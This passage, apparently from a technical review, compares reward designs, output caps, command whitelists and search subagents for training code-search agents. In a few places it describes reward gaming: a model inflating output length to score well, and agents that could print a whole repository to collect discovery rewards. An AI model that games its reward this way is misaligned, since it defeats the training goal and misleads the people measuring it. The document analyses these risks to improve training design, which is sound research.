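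Version 3 keeps the scaled advantage but drops the line-range score, leaving only the file score. Chen and colleagues explain that the coding agent that receives the results can use only file paths, and that many files in the answer key have no line ranges because they came from recorded agent runs instead of patches. The line-range score also did little to discourage broad answers, because a submitted range counted as correct if it covered at least half of the true range, even if it spanned the whole file.

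| Version | Drift from the starting model (KL) | Turns | Mean F-beta | Median F-beta | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 3.8 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.641 | 0.486 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.9 | 0.526 | 0.556 | 0.589 | 0.483 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 0.576 | 0.714 | 0.677 | 0.435 |

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Chen and colleagues say its fall from 0.31 to 0.09 came from moving the efficiency signal from the reward to the advantage. That is plausible because version 1 can reverse the order of two rollouts. But version 2 also changed the signal, from a discount above four calls to a discount below four, and they trained each version only once. A cleaner test would compare the same factor applied to the reward in one version and to the advantage in the other.

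Lower drift also didn't mean better search. Version 2 drifted least and had the lowest precision and the lowest mean score.

Version 3 found files most precisely, and its results saved the coding agent the most work. Chen and colleagues describe it as better than the other two on both quality and cost, but it had the lowest recall and submitted an average of only 1.31 files per issue. Its training reward was also higher, at 0.60 to 0.65 compared with 0.45 to 0.48, but this is weak evidence of better searches because the reward no longer included line ranges.

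*Small Agents with Semantic Search* reports a similar drawback to scoring several things at once. Adding class and function scores to a file-level reward lowered file-level F1 on SWE-bench Lite from 67.3% to 65.2%, but raised function-level F1 from 9.5% to 13.8%. The extra scores are therefore worth including if a later step uses the function-level results.

### Longer text after the drift was fixed

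Version 2 brought a new problem, which Chen and colleagues call length exploitation. The model's average output rose from about 400 tokens to a peak of about 2,000 between steps 400 and 500, then slowly declined. Version 1 had a smaller rise, to about 1,500 tokens, and recovered sooner. Version 3 stayed between 300 and 400 tokens.

Chen and colleagues suggest that scaling the advantage rewarded long outputs that happened to score well. But version 3 scales the advantage in the same way and its outputs stayed short, so the line-range score must also have contributed, perhaps by encouraging longer outputs. They don't report whether the extra text was reasoning, tool calls or lists of ranges.

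CodeGrep's efficiency term counted calls, and the model's text grew anyway. Adding an efficiency term to a shell agent's reward carries a similar risk, because an agent rewarded for making fewer calls could make each one broader.

### Weighting precision above recall

The β in F-beta sets the minimum probability of being correct at which a file is worth submitting. Suppose an issue requires changes to two files and the agent has already found one. Adding a second file brings the score to 1 if the file is correct and to 0.5 if it is wrong.

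| β | Score with one correct file | Chance of being correct that makes a second file worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 11% |

Pan et al. and Chen et al. both used a value of 0.5 throughout, so neither shows what effect that choice had. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* compares values of 1 and 2, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a semantic search tool and a terminal. The scores below are for files, and the second benchmark covers seven languages other than Python.

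| Reward | SWE-bench Lite: F1 | Precision | Recall | Multi-SWE-bench Flash: F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 67.3% | 64.8% | 72.7% | 54.0% | 67.1% | 52.8% |
| F2 (β = 2) | 55.5% | 47.0% | 75.8% | 48.3% | 49.9% | 58.9% |
| F1 with a turn penalty | 67.3% | 65.3% | 71.6% | 53.4% | 66.5% | 51.8% |

Weighting the reward towards recall raised recall by 3 to 6 percentage points but lowered precision by more than 17 points. β clearly affects the model's behaviour, so a value of 0.5 should make the model submit fewer doubtful files.

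However, rewarding precision affects only what the agent submits. An agent can print half the repository, submit one correct file and still get a precision of 1. Pan and colleagues used a reward that favoured precision and did nothing to encourage tool calls, but their agent still learned to make more of them during training.

### Rewards and penalties for turns

After CodeScout-14B's reward collapsed because the agent ran out of steps, Sutawika and colleagues added 1 to the reward of any rollout that ended in exactly four turns, the limit. The reward was otherwise the sum of three F1 scores, so the bonus raised its maximum from 3 to 4.

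The agent receives the bonus only for ending on the last possible turn, though they describe it as encouraging the agent to end on time. A perfect answer on turn 3 scores 3, and the same answer on turn 4 scores 4. An entirely wrong answer on turn 4 scores 1, as much as an answer on turn 3 that names the right file but the wrong module and function.

The bonus can still help an agent that rarely submits. Suppose one of four rollouts submits a wrong answer on turn 4 and the others run out of turns. Without the bonus, all four score zero and the group provides no training signal. With the bonus, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the rollout that submitted has an advantage of +0.75. Because unfinished rollouts don't enter the update, training would reinforce submitting without directly penalising running out of turns.

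The bonus probably causes unnecessary searching on easy issues, but there is little evidence of how much this matters. On one published Django issue, CodeScout-14B searched for three turns and then submitted. CodeScout-4B, which had a limit of six turns and no bonus, did the same.

Nobody has tested the bonus on its own. Sutawika and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the bonus and a four-turn limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, it scored higher than CodeScout-4B on file-level F1 (54.8% compared with 51.8%) but lower on function-level F1 (23.3% compared with 29.0%). The two models had different turn limits, which could explain either result. Even if the limits had matched, a 3-point gap in file-level F1 would be weak evidence, because changing the training algorithm alone, with the bonus in place, moved that score between 47.6% and 54.8%.

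CodeScout also tried rewarding parallel tool calls, but this lowered performance, so it requested them in the prompt instead. CodeScout-4B then often made parallel calls, but CodeScout-14B did not.

*Small Agents with Semantic Search* takes the opposite approach and charges for turns:

R = R_task × [1 − min(0.08, 0.01 × max(0, T − 2))] + R_format

T is the number of turns. The first two carry no penalty, and each later one subtracts 1% of the task reward, up to a total of 8%. The agent has at most 10 turns, so it reaches the maximum penalty only if it uses them all. R_format is −0.5 if the agent never searches or never submits, and zero otherwise.

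The penalty had little effect on file-level F1, as the table above shows. The paper reports much shorter rollouts, from an average of about 8.5 turns after fine-tuning to 3.7 after reinforcement learning with the penalty. It gives no average for reinforcement learning without the penalty, so some of that drop may have happened without it. An otherwise similar agent with only ordinary terminal search still used more turns and tool calls under the same penalty, probably because it needed more guesses to find the right search terms.

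The length penalty multiplies the task reward, so a failed rollout scores zero however long it is. A wrong answer after ten wasted turns scores the same as one after three. The penalty therefore shortens successful searches but does little about unsuccessful ones.

### Credit for finding code and submitting it

Penalties on turns still give every action in a rollout the same credit. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *A²AGENT*, reward individual turns. Whenever a turn reveals correct code for the first time, its reward is

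r = δ_file + δ_module + δ_function

Each δ is the share of that type's correct locations that the turn newly revealed. The final turn instead earns the sum of the three F1 scores plus a commitment reward, which is the share of the correct locations the agent has seen that it includes in its answer. This share is averaged over files, modules and functions, excluding any type for which the agent saw no correct locations.

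Each turn is then credited with its own reward and a discounted share of everything that follows:

G_t = r_t + 0.9 × G_(t+1)

One of the published rollouts shows how this differs from an outcome reward. In the issue the agent was given, Sphinx, a documentation generator, printed a return type where it shouldn't. The fix belongs in the function `merge_typehints`. The agent searched for four turns, opened the function on the fifth, ran one more search to confirm it and submitted the right answer.

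The table gives the credit for each turn in that rollout and in a hypothetical version where the agent submits the wrong file at the end. The values are based on the discovery coming on turn 5. Kim and colleagues omit most of the output from turn 4, so the function may already have appeared there.

| Turn | Action | Outcome reward: right / wrong answer | Credit from Kim and colleagues' method: right / wrong answer |
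|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search file summaries | 3 / 0 | 4.09 / 1.97 |
| 2 | Read the summary of an irrelevant file | 3 / 0 | 4.55 / 2.19 |
| 3 | Follow that file's imports | 3 / 0 | 5.05 / 2.43 |
| 4 | Search the code for keywords | 3 / 0 | 5.62 / 2.70 |
| 5 | Open `merge_typehints` | 3 / 0 | 6.24 / 3.00 |
| 6 | Search again to confirm | 3 / 0 | 3.60 / 0 |
| 7 | Submit | 3 / 0 | 4.00 / 0 |

When the answer is wrong, the turns that led to the function keep some credit and later turns get none. This suits an agent that searched well but submitted the wrong answer.

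The credit is still imperfect. Turns 2 and 3 led nowhere, yet they get more credit than turn 1 because they are closer to the discovery. Turn 6 gets less than turn 5 mostly because it comes after the discovery. These numbers are useful only when compared with how other rollouts did at the same point.

### Comparing actions that follow the same history

Kim and colleagues sample eight rollouts per issue and group turns that have the same preceding action, or the same two preceding actions. Within each group, they turn credits into advantages the way GRPO does for whole rollouts. The final advantage of a turn is

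A = 1/6 × A_rollout + 1/3 × A_1 + 1/2 × A_2

where A_1 and A_2 come from the groups that share one and two preceding actions. A turn with no match at some depth gets zero for that term.

Suppose a second Sphinx rollout begins with the same two actions. On turn 3 it searches for `autodoc_typehints`, a setting named in the issue, then opens the right function on turn 4 and submits on turn 5. The search is then worth 5.94, compared with 5.05 for following imports. If these are the only two turns in both groups, the search scores +1 in each and following imports scores −1. Even if the rollout that followed imports has an overall advantage of +1.22, the turn it spent following them has an advantage of −0.63, whereas GRPO would have given that turn +1.22.

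In a group of two, the scores are +1 and −1 however small the difference in credit, unless the credits are equal. The grouping also compares only the last two actions, so the agents may have seen different things earlier. Kim and colleagues tried comparing longer histories, but too few turns matched and F1 fell.

Their training objective also differs from GRPO's. The model imitates its own rollouts, with each turn weighted by exp(1.5 × A), kept between 0.1 and 3. The wasted turn above would have a weight of about 0.39. The model therefore imitates bad actions less, but training never pushes it away from them.

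The table shows F1 scores for an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-Bench Verified. All versions began with fine-tuning on successful rollouts.

| Training | Files | Modules | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 66.2% | 41.2% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 67.5% | 42.3% | 34.3% |
| Discovery rewards, without the next two parts | 71.0% | 45.6% | 38.7% |
| Discovery rewards and grouping | 71.7% | 46.4% | 39.6% |
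| Discovery and commitment rewards | 72.2% | 47.1% | 40.2% |
| All three | 73.3% | 48.0% | 41.0% |

The discovery rewards seem to account for most of the improvement over GRPO, 3.5 of the 5.8 points for files, though some of those 3.5 points may come from the change of objective. Grouping and the commitment reward each add a point or two. Gains that small are hard to distinguish from chance because each score comes from one test run on 500 issues.

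The finished agent averaged 54.1% across the three F1 scores, compared with 53.3% for CodeScout-14B. On SWE-Bench Pro the gap was larger, 43.2% to 39.8%. Kim and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of 1.58% and 8.55%, not as percentage points.

Their agent reaches this average differently from CodeScout-14B. For functions, it had higher recall (54.4% vs. 40.3%) but lower precision (37.2% vs. 43.7%). The commitment reward would tend to produce this difference, because it gives credit for every correct location the agent submits after seeing it and has no penalty for wrong ones. But the agents also use different tools, so the rewards may not be the cause.

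If the agent has an open shell, discovery rewards could encourage overbroad commands, because a command that prints the entire repository reveals every correct location at once and earns the maximum reward of 3. Kim and colleagues' agent had no shell, so it may not have had this problem. One remedy would be to reduce the discovery reward as the output gets longer, but none of these projects tried it.

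### Credit for individual shell commands

Grouping by exact history also works less well in a shell, because an agent can write the same search in many ways. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) instead compare commands by structure. Their software parses each command into a list of tokens for its control structures, program names and arguments. The distance between two commands is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divided by the length of the longer list.

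For example, `rg -F "hotel" corpus.jsonl` has four tokens. Adding `| head -n 3` brings the total to seven, if the pipe isn't counted, so the distance between the two commands is 3/7, or 0.43. Replacing "hotel" with "Oberoi family" should add little or no distance, because the method is designed to ignore specific names and values. It can therefore distinguish a capped search from an uncapped one more easily than a good search term from a bad one. Su and Wen acknowledge that commands with similar structures can have very different effects.

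The advantage of each turn has three parts:

- The episode part compares the whole rollout's reward with the median for its group.
- The action part compares the rollout's reward with the average for other rollouts that used structurally similar commands at the same turn.
- The tree part compares the average reward after one kind of command with the average after all the commands tried from a similar history.

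The action and tree parts can give the same search credit of opposite sign. Suppose two of four rollouts begin with a filtered search and both succeed, while the other two begin with an uncapped search and only one succeeds. In the action part, both filtered searches get zero because they did equally well, while the successful uncapped search gets +1 and the failed one gets −1. In the tree part, filtered searches get +0.25 and uncapped ones get −0.25. Depending on how training weights the two parts, the successful uncapped search could get the most credit, even though uncapped searches succeeded less often.

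Kim and colleagues leave the current action out of their groups because comparing a command only with similar ones does not show whether that kind of command was a good choice.

Su and Wen trained Qwen3-14B with six turns per task on a mixture of database, table, health-record and file tasks. On average, the full method did better than its episode part alone. The table gives the share of exactly correct results.

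| Version | Text answers | File edits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.5% | 38.1% | 21.9% |
| Without the action part | 38.2% | 32.9% | 17.2% |
| Without the tree part | 42.5% | 30.6% | 22.0% |
| Episode part only | 39.0% | 30.7% | 10.9% |

These results depend heavily on the maximum length of the command sequences that the method compares. The full method compares sequences of up to three commands. When the limit is two, accuracy on text answers falls to 29.8%, below the 39.0% for the episode part alone. Such a sharp change suggests either that the method is fragile or that results vary a lot between training runs.

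Training was stable, with bounded KL and steadily rising success, while other methods had spikes in KL, early loss of variety or stalled rewards. Su and Wen stopped any run whose KL began to vary too widely, so the comparison doesn't show which methods would eventually have collapsed. Calculating the advantages took about 0.02 seconds per step, no longer than with a standard method.

A separate technique, σ-Reveal, helps the trained agent decide where to look. Before the first command, it adds part of the file tree to the prompt, up to a token limit. It favours files that the task names, files near the top of the tree and file types that suit the task. The added text raised the average input per turn from about 990 tokens to 1,110.

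On 150 harder tasks, averaging 27 files each, σ-Reveal mattered more than the new way of assigning credit. Given six turns, the trained model scored 22.9% without σ-Reveal and 29.9% with it. GiGPO, an existing method that compares actions taken from the same state, scored 27.1% without σ-Reveal. Su and Wen don't report GiGPO with σ-Reveal, so their method's advantage over GiGPO on these tasks may come entirely from the better starting view. σ-Reveal would do little for the Wikipedia agent, which has only one file to search.

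### When a penalty ends the search too early

With a penalty on turns, searching further is worthwhile only if the agent is likely enough to find something. Suppose an issue requires changes to two files and the agent has found one by turn 3. Submitting then earns an F1 of 0.67, which the penalty in *Small Agents with Semantic Search* reduces to 0.66. Four more turns are worthwhile if they have at least an 8% chance of revealing the second file.

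A flat penalty of 0.05 per turn, similar to the per-call penalty that Zeng and colleagues used, reduces the reward by 0.2 over the same four turns. The agent would need a 60% chance of success to justify them. An agent trained this way should learn to submit the first plausible file, especially on the hardest issues, where more searching is least certain to help.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as basic GRPO does, can make a tiny penalty severe. Suppose four rollouts all answer correctly, three of them in three turns and the fourth in seven turns. With the 1% penalty, their rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95. The longer rollout has an advantage of −0.03 before the division and −1.73 after it, which is about twice as negative as the advantage of a wrong answer in the earlier example with two successes and three failures. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* leaves out the division,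 which may be one reason its penalty did so little harm.

Its recall did fall by about one percentage point on both benchmarks. A difference that small could be chance, but the researchers also tested early stopping more directly by making the trained agent submit after its first batch of tool calls. File-level F1 fell from 67.3% to 61.9% on SWE-bench Lite and from 53.4% to 51.3% on Multi-SWE-bench Flash. The agent made almost the same number of semantic searches either way (2.00 compared with 2.06), but it could no longer read and check the files it had found before answering. A penalty that counts every turn equally can therefore discourage checking as much as searching.

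Other methods can have the same effect without an explicit penalty. In the Sphinx rollout, the 0.9 discount lowers the credit for turn 5 from 6.60 to 6.24 because the agent ran one more search before submitting. Of Chen and colleagues' three agents, version 3 used the fewest turns and had the lowest recall, which is consistent with stopping too early. Its β of 0.5 doesn't explain the difference, because the other two versions used the same value.

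Two of these projects discourage agents from answering without searching. CodeGrep's later versions give zero reward to a rollout with no tool calls, and *Small Agents with Semantic Search* subtracts 0.5. Neither rule affects an agent that runs one search and stops. When most issues require changes to only one file, this behavior can be easy to miss because rollouts get shorter while average F1 stays steady. It shows most clearly in recall on issues that require changes to several files.

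## Restricting commands and capping their output

Limits on the shell take effect from the first rollout, whereas a change to the reward makes overbroad commands less likely only after many updates. They range from a sentence of advice in the prompt to replacing the shell with a single tool. Researchers have rarely tested one limit at a time on an agent in training, so most of the evidence about their drawbacks comes from models that were not being trained or from comparisons in which several things changed at once.

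### Rules in the prompt

Advice in the prompt uses only a few dozen tokens and doesn't restrict what the agent can do. The agent trained by Salemi and colleagues consistently ended its searches with `head`, as instructed in its prompt, but it came to request more lines than the prompt recommends. It had also learned to use `head` from its cold-start examples, so the prompt probably explains only part of the habit.

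Weaker models follow such rules less reliably. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes RARG, an untrained search agent. Its developers instruct the model to rank the documents once, search them with `rg`, and rank them again only when it has run out of things to try. The basic version of the agent ranked the documents 1.2 times per question with GPT-5.4-mini and 9.1 times with the weaker GPT-5.4-nano. This is a concern for shell search, where most of the trained models are small.

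### Lists of permitted programs

A whitelist limits the agent to a fixed set of programs. The Wikipedia agent can use only 14 programs, which it can join with pipes, so it has far fewer ways to change files or start long-running jobs.

Restricting a shell to a list of allowed programs doesn't make it read-only. `sed -i` edits a file in place, `find -delete` removes files, and `awk` can start other programs. Anyone who needs to protect the files has to check the arguments as well, or make the files read-only.

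The list also does almost nothing to prevent overbroad commands, since `cat corpus.jsonl` uses a permitted program and prints all 14 gigabytes. The list hardly limited the Wikipedia agent, which relied mainly on `rg` and `head` anyway.

Restricting an agent to fewer commands can lower its accuracy. Li and colleagues gave an untrained agent running on GPT-5.4 nano either an open Bash shell or just two tools, one for pattern search and one for reading files. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, it answered 73% correctly with the open shell and 61% with the two tools. With the open shell, it also made more tool calls per question, 35 compared with 19, and cost almost three times as much. The two-tool agent still did better than one with a retriever, which scored 45%. The exact size of these gaps is somewhat uncertain because the sample was only 100 questions.

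RARG has a narrower rule. The agent may run `ls` and `find` on part of the corpus but not on all of it, because listing a very large collection can stall for a long time. This restriction probably does little harm in a collection of web pages. It would do more harm in a code repository, where file and folder names are good clues to where code is. Su and Wen's agent, for instance, scored seven points higher on harder file tasks when its prompt included part of the file tree.

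### Caps on each output

An output cap is the most direct protection against an overbroad command. With the Wikipedia agent's cap of 2,048 tokens, the earlier search for "hotel" would return about 12 passages instead of 42,000. Five searches that each reached the cap would add 10,240 tokens, leaving about 6,100 tokens of the context for the prompt, reasoning and answer.

It is unclear whether this cap applied during training. Salemi and colleagues list it among their inference settings and say it is meant to stop broad retrieval from filling the context. Their reinforcement-learning settings include the context length and the six-turn limit, but no cap on individual outputs. The failures they describe suggest that training had no cap or a looser one, because capped outputs alone could not have filled the context.

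However, in the successful run, the number of lines requested per command stopped rising at about 12, which is also about how many passages fit under the cap. If the cap was active, requesting more lines would usually have returned no more text, which could explain why the increase stopped there.

If the software collects all of a command's output before trimming it, the cap still limits what enters the model's context, but a 14-gigabyte result can exhaust the machine's memory. `head` avoids this in a simple pipeline, because the search program stops soon after `head` has printed the requested number of lines.

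Limiting the number of lines isn't enough to cap output. Li and colleagues point out that many web pages and PDF exports end up as a few very long lines, so even `head -n 3` can return a lot of text. RARG therefore limits both the number of matches and their length. On BrowseComp-Plus, the agent receives at most 30 matches of up to 1,000 characters each, for a maximum of about 7,500 tokens plus file names.

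The main cost of a cap is that it can cut off the useful match, because `rg` doesn't sort by relevance. RARG addresses this by changing the order of the search:

1. An embedding model, which compares numerical representations of meaning, ranks the documents against a query that the agent writes.
2. The software saves a list of the top 10,000 documents.
3. `rg` searches those documents in ranked order, using a single thread because its usual parallel search would scramble the order.
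4. The search stops once it has enough matches.

A more elaborate version, RARG++, also gives the agent a few relevant paragraphs to start from. It then collects up to 500 matches per search, ranks them individually and keeps the best 30.

On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with GPT-5.4-mini, the open-shell agent from Li and colleagues scored 78% and made 99 tool calls per question. Basic RARG scored 80% with 30 calls, and RARG++ scored 84% with 24. The reduction in calls is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. These systems also differ in their rules for clearing old results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap or the ban on listing the corpus.

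Ranking individual matches can also hurt performance. On BRIGHT, a set of tasks that require a ranked list of relevant documents, RARG++ scored 50.6 out of 100 for ranking quality, while the version with starting paragraphs but without this ranking scored 53.4. Concentrating on the strongest matches seems to work better for questions with one answer than for tasks that reward finding many documents.

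Capping output during training may also teach the agent to rely on the cap, and it could then do badly in a shell that lacks one. A broad command with uncapped output can overflow the context and lose the agent its reward, which gives it some reason to search narrowly. A cap weakens that incentive because a search that matches 42,000 passages takes up no more of the context than one that matches 12.

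### Faster searches return the same text

Salemi and colleagues also sped up their searches in two ways. The first splits the corpus into 32 parts and searches them in parallel, which cut the average search time from 5.39 seconds to 0.71. The second, Pruned Adaptive Command Execution (PACE), builds a lookup table from words to the passages that contain them, then runs the original command only on passages that could match. Searches with PACE take 0.07 seconds on average. The table takes about 21 minutes to build and occupies 2.8 gigabytes.

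Both methods return the same output as an ordinary search, so neither saves context. PACE also helps least with the broadest commands, because the software goes back to scanning the whole file if even the rarest search term is too common or too many passages could match.

Search time was also a small part of the total by then. With PACE, the agent took 7.93 seconds per question, compared with 4.77 for the fastest agent with a retriever. Salemi and colleagues attribute the remaining difference mainly to the longer text their model writes.

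### Limits on turns and parallel calls

A turn limit stops loops and runaway rollouts. But an agent that reaches the limit without submitting usually scores zero, as happened when CodeScout-14B's reward collapsed. Unlike a turn penalty, a turn limit also gives the agent no reason to finish early.

Some agents can make several tool calls in one turn, so the number of turns is a poor measure of how much they retrieve. Pan and colleagues allow their SWE-grep models up to eight calls per turn over four turns, the last of which is for the answer. They found that raising the number of parallel calls from four to eight let them cut the search from six turns to four without losing performance. Fewer turns save time because each one requires a round trip between the model and the user's computer.

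A turn limit doesn't necessarily save context. Three turns of eight parallel calls make 24 calls, which would total about 49,000 tokens if each returned 2,048. That is three times the Wikipedia agent's whole context. A turn limit therefore also needs a limit on parallel calls and a cap on each output.

Pan and colleagues blame the large amount of tool text from parallel calls for instability in training, especially with small models. Besides scaling advantages by the number of tool calls, they found these measures helpful:

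- They left overlong rollouts out of the update.
- They also left out rollouts in which the probabilities from the training software and the sampling software differed greatly.
- They removed any separate reward for correct formatting.
- They stopped a rollout and gave it zero reward as soon as it contained a malformed tool call or answer.

SWE-grep needed all this even though it had only a few search tools and no shell, so removing the shell doesn't remove the instability.

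### Clearing old results

Caps and call limits reduce what enters the context. Tool output can also be removed later, so the agent can search for longer without overflowing the context. Li and colleagues replace old results with short placeholders once the total passes 240,000 characters, keeping those from the latest 12 turns. The agent can still see that it ran a command, but not its output.

They tested five policies with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

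| Policy | Accuracy | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 72% | 28.5 | $0.072 |
| Cap of 50,000 characters per output | 75% | 29.0 | $0.072 |
| Cap of 20,000 characters per output | 69% | 30.0 | $0.059 |
| Cap of 20,000, with old results cleared | 77% | 36.9 | $0.111 |
| Cap of 20,000, with clearing and summaries | 73% | 35.4 | $0.102 |

Li and colleagues see a good balance here, where the agent forgets enough to keep revising its ideas but not so much that it loses track of what it was doing. Chance could also explain the results, since accuracy rises and falls with no clear pattern and the best and worst scores differ by eight questions.

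The tighter cap made each question about 18% cheaper than with no limits. Adding clearing to that cap nearly doubled the cost and led to seven more tool calls per question. Some of those calls may have repeated searches whose results had been cleared, or the agent may have had more room in its context to continue.

The right number of results to keep depends on how the model works. RARG keeps the latest 40 results because keeping 12 turns of them proved too much with GPT models, which often make several calls in a turn. It never clears the list of document rankings, so the agent always has a record of which documents it can search again.

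Clearing old results from the context could make training require more compute. Sutawika and colleagues kept everything from earlier turns, partly so that each turn's text would directly continue the previous turn's. They could then train on a whole rollout as a single sequence, which was much more efficient. Replacing an old result with a placeholder breaks that continuity, so the software would have to process the text before and after the change separately.

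### Search tools with built-in limits

SWE-grep's main tools are `grep` for searching text, `glob` for matching file names and `read` for opening files. An agent with only these tools can't delete a file or start a program. But a search for a word that appears in every file can still return too much text, unless the tool limits its output.

*Small Agents with Semantic Search* tests a tool with such a limit, called colgrep. The agent describes the code it wants in plain English and gets back ten pieces of code by default, or 25 at most. Before any search, colgrep divides the repository into functions, classes and similar units, and represents every token in each unit as a vector. The score of unit u for query q is

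score(q, u) = Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(qᵢ, uⱼ)

For each query token qᵢ, the tool finds the most similar token uⱼ in the unit, then adds up those similarities.

The researchers trained two versions of an agent based on Qwen3-1.7B. Both had a read-only terminal, and one also had colgrep. Each version learned from examples made with its own tools, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded finding the right files. The table gives F1 scores after that training.

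| Search tools | Files, SWE-bench Lite | Files, seven other languages | Classes, SWE-bench Lite | Functions, SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal only | 63.75% | 50.16% | 45.05% | 25.05% |
| Terminal and colgrep | 67.29% | 54.00% | 33.09% | 9.53% |

Semantic search was better at finding files but much worse at finding functions. The paper suggests that exact matching helps tell similar symbols apart. The trained agent could have filtered colgrep's results by an exact pattern, but it rarely did.

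The file-only reward explains only part of the gap, because the colgrep agent reached just 13.8% for functions even with class and function scores added to the reward. Another cause may be that the agent submits exactly the range of lines that colgrep returns, as it did in two of the three published rollouts. One of those ranges was 423 lines long. Such a range can easily include functions that don't need to change.

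One of these rollouts also shows how a trained agent can still write overbroad commands. The issue asked for a Python library, xarray, to show units in its summary of a dataset. The terminal-only agent began with this search:

`grep -rn "unit" xarray/ --include=*.py`

The pattern matches every line of Python in that folder containing "unit", including lines with words such as "units". The agent eventually followed one match to the documentation of an unrelated function and submitted the wrong file. The colgrep agent described the feature and found the right file in its first turn.

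On the seven other languages, colgrep's advantage in file F1 shrank from 17.0 points before training to 11.7 after fine-tuning and 3.8 after reinforcement learning. A bounded search tool therefore helps most while the model is still bad at choosing search patterns, which is also when overbroad commands are most likely to disrupt training. In another test, with a small penalty on turns, the colgrep agent used 29% fewer tokens and was 44% faster on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to build the index.

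Both agents kept their terminals, so these results show only the effect of adding a bounded tool to a shell, not of replacing the shell with that tool.

### A single tool that jumps to definitions

RepoNavigator, described in *One Tool Is Enough* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), has the tightest limit of these systems because its agent has only one tool, `jump`. The agent names a file and a symbol in it, such as a function call, and receives the code that defines the symbol.

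The tool uses a language server, the software behind "go to definition" in code editors. For a plain name, the server looks first in the current function, then in any enclosing functions, then in the rest of the file, and finally among Python's built-in names. For an expression such as `a.b`, it determines the type of `a` and looks for `b` in that type and its parent types. It follows imports into other files when necessary.

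With this design, the agent can't run a text search, so no pattern can match half the repository. A single definition is usually short, although a large class can still be many lines long.

This restriction limits the agent to code connected to its starting point. Zhang and colleagues supplied that point in the prompt, both for their agent and for the systems they compared it with. They argue that repeated jumps from there can reach all the code that needs to change, apart from code that the program alters while running. Whether they can depends heavily on the starting point, because `jump` leads from a use to a definition and never from a function to the code that calls it. The agent can therefore miss a fault in a caller. It also can't search configuration files for a phrase from an error message.

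Zhang and colleagues trained their agents without a cold start. Half the reward came from the answer's overlap with the correct functions, and half from the share of tool calls that succeeded. The 7-billion-parameter model's function-level F1 on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 16% to 27%. Before training, they removed any task that the untrained model failed in all 16 attempts, which also makes training without a cold start easier.

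They then trained the same model with additional tools, rewarding it only for its answer. Each score below is the number of functions in both the agent's answer and the answer key, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Tools | Overlap with the correct functions |
|---|---|
| `jump` | 24.28% |
| `jump` and GetStruc | 24.00% |
| `jump`, GetClass and GetFunc | 21.44% |
| All four | 13.71% |

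More tools gave worse results, and using all four nearly halved the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each new tool is another unfamiliar interface for the model, and that searching the whole repository gives it more wrong places to choose from. They also argue that a longer series of calls is more likely to include an error. If each of five calls has a 90% chance of success, all five succeed only 59% of the time. This argument favours a single tool only if it needs fewer calls or fails less often.

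The result may not apply to a shell, because models' earlier training includes many shell commands, whereas GetClass and GetFunc are specific to these agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a function-level F1 of 44% with `jump` and 62% with the terminal used by Sutawika and colleagues, though the two projects built their answer keys slightly differently.

### When the agent narrows its own commands

CodeScout-14B had a full terminal but ended up using almost only `rg` and `sed`. CodeScout-4B kept using `cat`, `find` and `xargs` as well.

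Sutawika and colleagues conclude that a small set of programs is enough for code localization, which would be useful where security matters. This is a good argument for restricting a finished agent. If the agent never uses the other programs, removing them has almost no downside and closes off some ways to do damage.

The case for restricting the agent before training is weaker. CodeScout-14B narrowed its choice of programs without a whitelist, so a whitelist could have saved at most some early exploration. The narrowing also doesn't prove that the other programs were useless, since reinforcement learning often makes a model's behaviour less varied. CodeScout-4B used more programs than CodeScout-14B and found files about as well on SWE-Bench Verified. The result from Li and colleagues suggests that a short whitelist can reduce accuracy on questions over a large text collection.

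A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with a full terminal and once with only `rg` and `sed`. Even the restricted version would need an output cap. In a large Python project, `rg "self"` can match tens of thousands of lines, and `sed -n '1,5000p'` prints up to 5,000 lines of a file.

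## Handing search to a separate trained agent

An output cap limits how much text a search adds to the context, but that text stays there while the agent edits and tests. Some projects therefore assign searching to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) describes a subagent that runs the exploration commands, filters the raw output and returns only a condensed result. A broad search can still fill the subagent's context, but the raw output never enters the main agent's context.

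The main agent does a lot of searching that it could hand to a separate agent. *FastContext* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 runs of GPT-5.4 on GitHub issues and found that reading and searching took up 56% of the model's tool-use turns and 46.5% of its tokens.

### What the search agent passes on

CodeGrep runs once, before the coding agent starts. It can make up to 24 calls before answering, and its software cuts each result to 4,096 characters, so the results total at most about 98,000 characters. CodeGrep then adds an average of 1.31 file paths to the coding agent's prompt. The coding agent has no special training and can still search for itself.

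The main agent runs FastContext on demand, like any other shell command. It passes a question in plain English and gets back file paths, line ranges and short notes.

Pan and colleagues also have their search agent return files and line ranges instead of a written summary. In a summary, a small, fast model can draw the wrong conclusion and mislead the stronger model. A list of locations is also easy to score against an answer key, which simplifies reinforcement learning.

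### One Django issue

Chen and colleagues follow one issue with and without CodeGrep. In Django, a Python web framework, adding an optional one-to-one field to an SQLite database caused a crash. The fault was in `related.py`, which marked every such field as unique.

Without CodeGrep, the coding agent took 74 actions, used 3.2 million tokens and produced no patch. It began by searching for `oauth2`, a name from the reporter's example that appears nowhere in Django. Most of its 35 terminal calls were `find` and `grep` commands over the whole repository, and none of the 13 files it opened or edited contained the fault.

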